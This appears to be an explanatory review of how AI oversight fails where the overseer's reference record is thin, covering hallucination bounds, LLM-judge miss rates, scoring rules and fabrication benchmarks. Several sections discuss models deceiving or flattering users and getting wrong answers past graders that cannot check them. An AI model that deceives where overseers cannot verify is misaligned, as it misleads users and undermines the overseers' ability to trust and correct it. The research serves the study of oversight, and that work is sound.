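# AI Oversight Where the Overseer's Reference Record Is Incomplete

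## What overseers check against, and how checking fails

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces during training, in tests before release, or in everyday use. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers first train on an enormous body of text to continue a text plausibly, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The overseer, a person or another program, seldom knows the right answer and so compares the model's answer with something trusted, such as an encyclopedia, an answer key, a log, a measurement, or an expert's label. All of these have gaps, which tend to be on subjects that few people have written about, and the model has had little chance to learn about those subjects too.

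Suppose a user asks a model who wrote a certain soil chemistry paper that has two citations. The model replies with three names that are plausible for the field. The grader can't find the paper in its database, so it has no basis for judging the names, but it still has to return a mark. The names are very likely wrong. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates above 98% on papers with at most two citations, when the prompt gave models no way to decline. If the paper had been famous, the model would have been more likely to name its authors correctly, and the grader would have caught a mistake.

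### The training record and the reference record

That example involves gaps in two different records. The reference record is everything the overseer can check an answer against. The training record is what the model's training data contained about the subject. A record's coverage is how fully it documents a subject. One record can cover a subject well while the other covers it poorly, but people easily confuse the two kinds of coverage because subjects that are obscure on the web tend to be obscure in databases too.

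| | Reference record full | Reference record thin |
|---|---|---|
| **Training record full** | The authors of a famous paper, with a bibliographic database to check them against | An internet standard that thousands of web pages discuss, with a list of amendments that lacks its replacement |
| **Training record thin** | A company's sales for last March, with the company's own ledger to check them against | The authors of a paper with two citations, which the grader's database lacks |

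In the ledger case, the model will often be wrong because nobody outside the company ever saw the figure, but the overseer will notice. The model has probably learned enough about the internet standard to answer correctly, but if it didn't, the overseer might not notice. Subjects like the standard are good places to look for deception because ignorance is a poor explanation for a false answer about them.

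Thin reference records are common. When Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write an encyclopedia from memory, Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects that came up. An overseer with only Wikipedia would face many unverifiable claims about the rest, meaning claims that the available reference record neither supports nor contradicts. Many unverifiable claims are true, though a model can also write fluently about things it never learned.

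Most research on obscure subjects varies only the training record. Researchers take the long tail, the many subjects that each get few mentions, sort these subjects by citations or another measure of popularity, and grade models' answers against a complete answer key. These studies move down the left-hand column of the table and measure how often models are wrong when the overseer can detect every error.

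### Fabrication, deception and sycophancy

The same wrong answer can have several causes, and an overseer who reads only the answer may be unable to tell which one produced it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of misleading model output, gives the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have had no accurate information and produced a plausible continuation. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence and agreed with the user anyway, because its training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

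These explanations correspond roughly to fabrication, sycophancy and deception. They differ in what the model represents as true. A model can represent something as true without having beliefs as a person does, if it contains information about the right answer that can guide its output. For instance, it may answer correctly unless something pushes it toward another answer.

Fabrication is stating invented specifics, such as a name, a date or a court case, as fact, whatever the cause. Many studies call it hallucination, a broader term that also covers answers that contradict a source document. Typically, the model represents nothing definite about the matter, so its statement doesn't conflict with anything it represents. Deception is saying or implying something the model represents as false, in a way that produces a false belief. Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user believes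 or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. A sycophantic model may well represent the right answer, and a tester can detect the sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and asking again.

Shi and colleagues use "deception" more broadly, for any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so all three versions of the supplement story count. They chose this definition to avoid disputes about machine minds, and it worked well for sorting 50 existing benchmarks. But it is too broad for asking whether models deceive more where nobody can check. It would count a merely ignorant model as deceptive, and ignorance is more common on obscure subjects.

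Other researchers use narrower definitions. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, tells its judge model that a lie is a statement the assistant believes to be false when making it, so a sincere factual error doesn't count. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own inner judgment at the time of reporting. This definition is narrower still because it excludes what a model only implies, and a model can mislead effectively by implication.

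The categories overlap. A model that agrees with a user against its own representation of the facts is both sycophantic and deceptive, and a model that makes up a source while internally representing that it has none is both fabricating and deceiving. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that no training can make a model report errors it does not internally represent. If so, rewarding candour could reduce deception while leaving much of the model's ignorance unchanged.

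The three failures should also depend on different gaps. Fabrication out of ignorance should depend on gaps in the training record. Deception and sycophancy, if they depend on either record, should depend on gaps in the reference record, because those gaps determine which false answers an overseer can't catch. This is a guess about mechanism, and it is hard to test while researchers lack a dependable way to tell what a model represents as true.

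### The rate of undetected error

Developers use human judgment most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a model towards the answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. Raters have to judge even the answers they cannot verify, and those ratings affect the model in the same way as any others.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer using instructions and sometimes a reference answer. Developers like judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, but agreeing with preferences is different from being right about facts.

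Whoever the overseer is, the errors that do the damage are those that get past it. Their rate is a product:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(missed given error)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds even if the two factors are not independent. The first factor belongs to the model and depends a good deal on the training record. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete coverage and the long tail among the causes of hallucination, along with grading schemes that treat an admission of uncertainty as a wrong answer. The second factor belongs to the overseer and depends on the reference record.

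The following figures are invented for illustration. If the model is wrong 5% of the time on well documented subjects and the overseer misses 10% of those errors, then 0.5% of all answers are undetected errors (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). If the model is wrong 40% of the time on poorly documented subjects and the overseer misses 80% of those errors, the rate is 32% (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32). This is 64 times higher because the model's error rate and the overseer's miss rate are each eight times higher. If only one of the two records were thin, only one of those rates would rise, and 4% of answers would be undetected errors in either case.

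This would barely show in the overseer's statistics. The overseer catches errors in 4.5% of answers on well documented subjects and 8% on poorly documented ones. If it never rejects a correct answer, it passes 95.5% of answers in the first group and 92% in the second, and someone reading those figures might reasonably conclude that the model does slightly worse on obscure material. But about one in 200 of the passed answers is wrong in the first group, and more than one in three in the second. If only a tenth of all questions concern poorly documented subjects, those questions produce about 88% of the undetected errors.

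Miss rates of this size can be realistic for automatic graders. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studies models that learn from an LLM judge's verdicts, judges at their default threshold rewarded between 18% and 55% of wrong answers. There is also decent evidence that the miss rate rises when the reference record is less complete.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that no judge, however intelligent, could have found from the system's reply alone. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which was reasonable, since the reply read like a careful refusal to guess. When the judge also saw the passages,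 it flagged the reply because the first passage contained a price range per square foot.

The same team used a public benchmark of claims and their sources to compare three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items it flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it.

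A judge can sometimes make up for a missing source with what it learned in training. But Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that judges grade badly on the questions they cannot answer themselves, and that a correct reference answer from a human expert fixes most of the problem. When a subject is so obscure that little about it appears in any model's training data, the judge and the model it grades are likely to lack the same knowledge, and the expert answer the judge needs is missing.

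An incomplete record can be worse than no record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges had summaries of both documents. In some runs they also had a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted the replacement from that record, so the old standard appeared to be still in force. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors with the summaries alone and 1 of 24 when the incomplete record was added. The other three judges also caught fewer errors with the record than without it. The test was small, with 24 cases from one collection, but the drop is very large, and missing entries are the usual way for a record to be incomplete.

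This suggests that oversight may fail first on poorly documented subjects. Suppose an overseer can tolerate undetected errors in 1% of answers. Oversight fails first on poorly documented subjects if, as people use a model on more and more of them, the undetected error rate on those subjects passes 1% while the rate on well documented subjects is still below it. The average across all subjects can stay below 1% for some time if poorly documented subjects are a small share of the work.

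That is an empirical claim and could be false. A model that abstains (says "I don't know") on obscure questions keeps the first factor low. In the illustration, reducing errors on thinly documented subjects from 40% to 5% of answers cuts the undetected rate from 32% to 4%. An overseer could also reject every unverifiable claim. It would then miss very few errors, but it would also reject many true statements, and few overseers would tolerate that for long. People may also ask harder questions about well documented subjects, in which case the first factor would differ by much less than eightfold. And the claim might hold for fabrication but fail for deception or sycophancy, which is a good reason to test each kind of error separately.

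### Counting errors where nobody has the answer

The claim is hard to test because both factors refer to ground truth, meaning the correct answer whether or not the overseer has it. Researchers can count errors only where someone has that answer, so studies of the long tail use subjects that are documented somewhere.

The authorship study is a good, careful example. Zhong and colleagues began with about 10 million records from one catalogue of academic papers and kept 19.2%. Most of the loss was harmless for this purpose, because they removed books, patents and papers in languages other than English. But their last filter kept only records whose title and first author's surname matched an entry in a second catalogue, and it removed 13.5% of the records that reached it. Some of those were presumably papers that the second catalogue lacked or recorded incorrectly, and a grader would struggle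 with the same papers. Even the least cited papers in the final dataset therefore have matching entries in two databases.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades under other names. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, traces two of them. In medicine it is called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. If only the patients a doctor selects get the definitive test, estimates of the first test's accuracy can be badly off. Machine learning researchers speak of selective labels, after work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017 on outcomes that become visible only when someone has made a particular decision. An AI developer has the same problem when it estimates a model's error rate from only the answers that graders managed to check.

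The choice of questions also introduces bias. Saeed and Razniewski point out that standard factual benchmarks cover only what the experimenter thought to ask, and an experimenter who needs an answer key will mostly think of questions whose answers are already available.

The data cannot settle whether published error rates are too high or too low for subjects with no documentation at all, but they are probably too low. The rate for authorship is already 98%, so it could not be much higher. The miss rate is the more serious unknown, because measuring it requires a reference record that the researcher has and the overseer lacks.

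Shah and colleagues got around this by starting from a complete record and hiding part of it from the judges. The method works, but it reduces only the reference record. Internet standards are public documents that people discuss widely online, so the training record on them stays as full as it was, and the experiment belongs in the top right corner of the table. To study the bottom right corner, where the soil chemistry paper is, a researcher needs facts that are scarce in training data and for which there is a reliable answer that the overseer can't see.

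## Why models fabricate facts that were rare in training

Part of a model's error rate has a mathematical explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral thesis and got three different wrong titles.

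Birthdays and thesis titles are arbitrary facts: no rule connects them to anything else a model could have learned. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get that inequality right without having seen it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which was published in 1977. No rule determines that year, so a model can learn it only from repeated mentions.

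### Estimating what the training data missed

A model can't know an arbitrary fact that its training data left out. How often this matters depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is one the training data lacks. Alan Turing found a simple method for estimating the missing mass without observing the missing facts, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

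Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, drawn independently from a large body of text, and 200 of them are of people who come up only once. We can estimate the probability that the next mention will be of someone new by removing one mention at random and treating it as the next to arrive. The person is absent from the remaining 999 mentions only if the removed mention was one of those 200, so the estimate is 200/1,000, or 20%. On average, this exceeds the true probability, called the missing mass, by at most one divided by the number of mentions, here 0.001, although the error for any single sample can be larger.

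The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. If the other 800 mentions were of 100 famous people, two-thirds of the people in the data would be mentioned only once, but the estimate would still be 20%.

A model with a perfect memory would recall all 200 of those birthdays. The unavoidable errors are about people who never appear in the data, and the people mentioned once are useful only for estimating how often people missing from the data will come up.

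### Calibration

A model could avoid these errors by never naming a birthday it hasn't seen. It names such birthdays anyway because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, and base models tend to be calibrated.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to models that generate text. They group the statements that a model produces with the same probability, and compare that probability with the average frequency of those statements in real text. If the two match in every group, the model is calibrated. A model can be calibrated without knowing much, just as a forecaster is calibrated if they forecast the annual average chance of rain every day.

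Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If a model puts too much total probability on the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down a little, and the rest up, would reduce the penalty. Training reduces this penalty through small adjustments of this kind, so a well-trained base model should have few left to make.

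In the birthday example, if 20% of real birthday mentions are of people outside the training data, a calibrated model must also mention such people in roughly 20% of its output. It has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates for each person, so it is wrong 364 times in 365. Its error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

### The two bounds

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

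g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model g generates a false statement.
- MF is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by n, the number of training documents.
- Mis(g, p) is miscalibration, the distance between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies p after averaging p within groups of statements that the model rates about equally likely. It runs from 0 to 1.
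- s measures how rare truth is. False statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, which the user of the theorem can set.

The theorem assumes that every document states at most one fact, that all the training data is true, and that the documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. The model produces statements without being prompted.

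Kalai and colleagues added prompts and allowed "I don't know" as a valid response. In their version each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other questions. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − Mis₁

- err is the probability that the base model gives a wrong answer.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, ignoring "I don't know", divided by N, the number of training examples.
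- min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.
- Mis₁ is a simpler measure of miscalibration. Take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E|. Mis₁ is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their total share of real text.

The proof relates generation to a yes-or-no test in which half the answers are true and half are random wrong ones. The model accepts an answer if it gives that answer more than a threshold probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus small corrections. For people the training data never mentioned, which answers the model accepts can't depend on their real birthdays, so we can treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. The model is then wrong on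 half of these test items on average. Doubling that gives one, so before those corrections, the minimum error from these people is their whole share of the questions, which is the missing mass.

This lower bound on the error rate cannot be raised much, because the same paper describes a calibrated learner that comes close to it by memorising every answer it has seen and guessing evenly among the possible answers to the rest. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of possible wrong answers to any question.

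With only 1,000 mentions, both bounds are nearly useless. The third term of the singleton-rate theorem is about 2.4, which pushes the floor far below zero. The last term of the Kalai–Vempala bound is 0.196 at 99% confidence, which leaves less than half a percentage point of the original 20%. At the same singleton rate, the singleton-rate theorem's floor for a perfectly calibrated model is about 7.7% with a million mentions and about 19% with a billion.

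Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in data on that scale, because obscure material such as the notes of public meetings often has no second source, and because developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data. In many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample grows.

The theory fits birthdays better than it fits the rarely cited papers in the authorship study. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so its details shouldn't be singletons. Both teams noticed this problem with references and suggest that the model itself may be the cause, for instance because it has too little capacity to store so many details. The singleton rate is therefore only a lower bound on the fabrication rate, and a real model can do much worse on facts its training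 data repeated.

### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried the theory on bigram models, which are very simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records that listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records repeated to move the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. The share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate, and greater miscalibration reduces the theory's lower bound on the share of false records. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and didn't try to check it term by term.

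They then fine-tuned (trained further) four older language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer monofacts led to fewer false statements.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made models miscalibrated. They trained the smallest T5 model on a dataset with a monofact rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition helped them, reducing hallucination by 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to them.

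Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model overconfident about some of the facts it has learned, so that when it writes freely, it returns to those facts and strays less often into unfamiliar ones. This helps much less when the user picks the subject. On direct questions about a named person, the T5 model's error rate settled at about the level it had before the repetition, while the error rate of a model trained without the repetition kept slowly falling.

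If miscalibration lowers the floor, perhaps a badly calibrated model could escape hallucination altogether. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the Kalai–Vempala framework miscalibration alone is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate, g(U), as the probability it gives to statements that are absent from its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

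where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training data. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula. If there are 1,000 false statements for every true one and δ is 5%, then at least 98% of what the model produces beyond its training data is false. The only way to avoid hallucination entirely is never to produce an unseen statement.

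Kalai and Vempala had to assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, their error term grows with the number of training documents until the bound is trivial, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't require the assumption or depend on the amount of data. More data may still help if it leaves the model with less to make up, but a model that keeps producing unseen statements will keep hallucinating at a similar rate.

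The improvement is less impressive when translated back into missing mass, because the missing mass must then be divided by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the floor is about one in five million. The result is useful to a developer who can measure how often a model goes beyond its training data, but it is little help in determining how often a model must do so.

It also depends on the model having no basis for telling unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, but a model that works out a new sum or looks up a birthday has one. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

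### How abstention escapes the bounds

A language model doesn't have to hallucinate, despite the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate." Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict text very badly.

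Suppose the model in the birthday example recalls every birthday it has seen and abstains on the rest, although the real text always gives a date. All of the model's responses are above the probability threshold, but they make up only 80% of real text. Mis₁ is therefore 0.20, and subtracting it from the singleton rate of 0.20 leaves a floor of zero.

Developers can push a model in this direction during post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, says it is a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The bounds explain why base models fabricate, but not why fabrication persists in finished chatbots, which developers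 could have trained to abstain.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

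The remedy is old, and some school exams have used it: take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence c, meaning a probability c of being right, expects c − (1 − c)L points from answering. This is positive only if c > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

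| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, with four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple fix for hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the fix cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated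 the scoring rule, the fix improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

Stating the penalty helped even without the fix, but much too little. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the fix, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

This is good evidence that the usual metric penalizes a method that reduces hallucination. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason chatbots still guess, because the experiment didn't involve training models under different scoring rules.

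### Where the overseer comes in

The two bounds concern only the training record. A wrong birthday counts as an error whether or not anybody could have caught it, so the bounds apply to P(error) but not to P(missed given error). The rate of undetected error is the product of the two.

The scoring rule involves an overseer who has the right answer to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in a note that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. A penalty of 3 points doesn't discourage a wrong answer that the grader can't recognise as wrong.

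## Measured fabrication rates on well and poorly documented subjects

Researchers who measure how often models make things up usually report a "hallucination rate", but they calculate it in different ways. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, answers 790 correctly and 84 wrongly, and declines the other 126. Its hallucination rate could be any of these:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
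|---|---|---|
| All questions | 84/1,000 | 8.4% |
| Questions the model answered | 84/874 | 9.6% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 84/210 | 40% |

*FactNet* (2026), a multilingual test drawn from a very large database of facts, calculates the rate as a share of the questions the model answered. GPT-4o's rate was 22.4%, 35.7% and 44.1% in three tiers of languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) treats any response that doesn't match the reference answer as a hallucination, including wrong multiple-choice answers. Under that rule, the 126 refusals count as hallucinations too, and the model in the example scores 21%.

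How models compare also depends on whether fabrications are counted per mention or per response. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked whether the software packages that five models mentioned were real. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of mentions that were invented packages (5.02%) but the lowest share of responses containing one (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts.

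A fabrication rate calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly can hide the difference between famous and obscure subjects. For example, a model might give wrong answers to 40% of those questions in both groups and decline to answer the rest. If it answers 95% of all questions about famous subjects correctly, but only 20% of those about obscure ones, it is wrong on 2% of all questions in the first group and 32% in the second. The share of all questions answered wrongly is therefore the better measure of undetected error.

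### Hard questions with published answers

The 40% version comes from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. An automated agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The agent filtered out questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One remaining question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

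The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that declines every question gets 0. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at the benchmark's launch in 2025. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave incorrect answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), so it was wrong on about half of all questions.

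Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 still leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, must be around 57%.

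Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, is next at 8%. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is only informative alongside accuracy.

The benchmark is good evidence of progress on difficult specialist facts. It can't show whether the gap between well and poorly documented subjects has narrowed, for two reasons. It doesn't sort questions by how widely the answer appears, and it takes every answer from an authoritative publication, so the grader always has a complete reference record.

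### The authors of famous and obscure papers

Zhong and colleagues drew 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields and grouped them by citation count into 13 bins, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096, aiming for 100 papers per field in each bin. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for its authors.

The main error rate is the number of names the model invented plus the number of authors it left out, divided by the number of distinct names across the real and generated author lists. If a paper has four authors and the model gives two of them plus two strangers, there are four errors out of six distinct names, so the error rate is 67%, although only half of the model's names were wrong. By this measure, all three models had error rates over 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, the rates were 36.4% for GPT-4o,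 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For fabrication, the better figure is the share of the model's names that were invented. These are averages across the three models, next to how common such papers are in the 1.92 million from which the researchers drew their sample:

| Citations | Share of all papers | Names that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 94.2% |
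| 129–256 | 2.9% | 85.5% |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 70.2% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58.0% |
| 4,097 or more | 0.01% | 23.9% |

Almost all of the improvement is among the most cited papers. About 98.5% of papers have 256 citations or fewer, and in every bin up to that point the models invented at least 85% of the names they gave. That range includes papers with 100 citations, which most academics would consider a success.

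The trend holds for every combination of model and field, and when Zhong and colleagues controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations still cut the odds of an error by about a third. It is less certain that citations reflect how often a paper appeared in the models' training data. Developers don't publish that data, so the researchers searched an open training corpus for each paper's title alongside its first author. The average number of matches rose from 0.02 in the lowest bin to 661 in the highest, but in every bin except the highest the median paper had none. Google searches gave similar results. After the researchers discarded the highest fifth of the counts in each bin as outliers, papers with 0–2 citations averaged 3.2 hits and papers with 65–128 averaged 3.4. Citation counts clearly separate the classics from other papers, but among those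 other papers they may be a poor measure of web coverage.

A bigger problem is that the models had no way to decline to answer. The prompt told them to return only a list of names, and all six of its worked examples did so. The 98% figure therefore measures how often the models were wrong when forced to guess. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring how many of the errors would become abstentions to future work.

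Abstention could change the gap between fabrication rates on obscure and famous papers, as well as the overall rate. Suppose a model declined to answer questions about nine out of ten of the least cited papers but answered every question about the classics. Its fabrication rate per question would then be about 10% on the obscure papers (0.1 × 98.1%) and 24% on the famous ones, which reverses the result. The model would have to distinguish papers it can recall accurately from those it can't, and some evidence suggests that models can partly do this.

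### Failed recall and missing knowledge

A model that gives the wrong list of authors may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned something and been unable to retrieve it. To distinguish these cases, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same papers. Each question offered the true list and three lists of other researchers in the field, all the same length. On papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o chose the true list about 84% of the time, or 79% after correcting for guessing (0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score). When it had to write out the names itself, it scored 0.9% on the same papers.

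The researchers then made the wrong lists harder to reject. When they replaced only one true author in each list with a stranger from the same field, the corrected score stayed at 78%. When they used a collaborator of the first author instead, the score dropped to 53%.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect retrieval rather than absent knowledge. This is plausible for many papers, but 53% is a better guide than 79%, and even 53% could be too high. If the three wrong lists each replace a different author, the true list most resembles the other three, so a model could pick it without knowing anything about the paper. Recognition also requires much less knowledge than recall, since a vague link between a surname and a topic might be enough to pick the right list but won't produce five names.

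Still, the result complicates the account given by the birthday theorems, in which a model has no information about the facts it is missing. It also makes deception harder to study, because a model that can recognise the right answer in a test may not have had that answer available when it wrote the wrong one.

The models' internal states seem to reflect how well known a paper is before the models write any names. Zhong and colleagues trained linear predictors on the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, at the end of the question. These predictors explained about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a predictor given only the paper's title. A developer could perhaps use this signal to make a model decline to answer or run a search when a paper is unfamiliar.

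They also altered the models' internal states. On 50 papers that Qwen normally got right, pushing its state towards the pattern typical of failed papers raised the error rate from 10% to 70%. Random pushes of the same size raised it to between 30% and 48%, so a good part of the effect was simple disruption. Although the pattern may be good for predicting errors, pushing in the opposite direction didn't help the models recall authors they had failed to name.

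### Popularity and frequency as predictors

The link between popularity and accuracy was well established before this study. According to Zhong and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered factual questions better when their training data contained more relevant documents, and Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled with facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages.

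In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 15 models write a paragraph about each of 7,919 people, places, products and other subjects named in real conversations between users and chatbots. About half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page, and the models made more errors on those.

Some of that difference may come from the checking. An automatic checker compared each claim with up to ten web pages per subject, found by search, and only claims that the pages supported earned credit. On a thinly covered subject, a true claim can look like a model error because none of the pages mentions it. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues removed subjects for which they found no usable web pages, and models probably do worst on those. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids the checking problem by asking about concepts that don't exist. Models behave much the same on these as on rare concepts.

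If obscurity leads to errors, an overseer with access to the training data might be able to predict which answers are wrong by counting how often the relevant words appear there. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two small RedPajama models whose 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On general knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's words scored about 0.6, and the model's own confidence in its answer was a better predictor.

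Adding frequency to confidence helped a little. It raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions. On another set, the same classifier improved from 59% to 73%, but results varied widely between runs, and a plain cut-off on confidence had already reached 64%. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to memorised or stock phrases.

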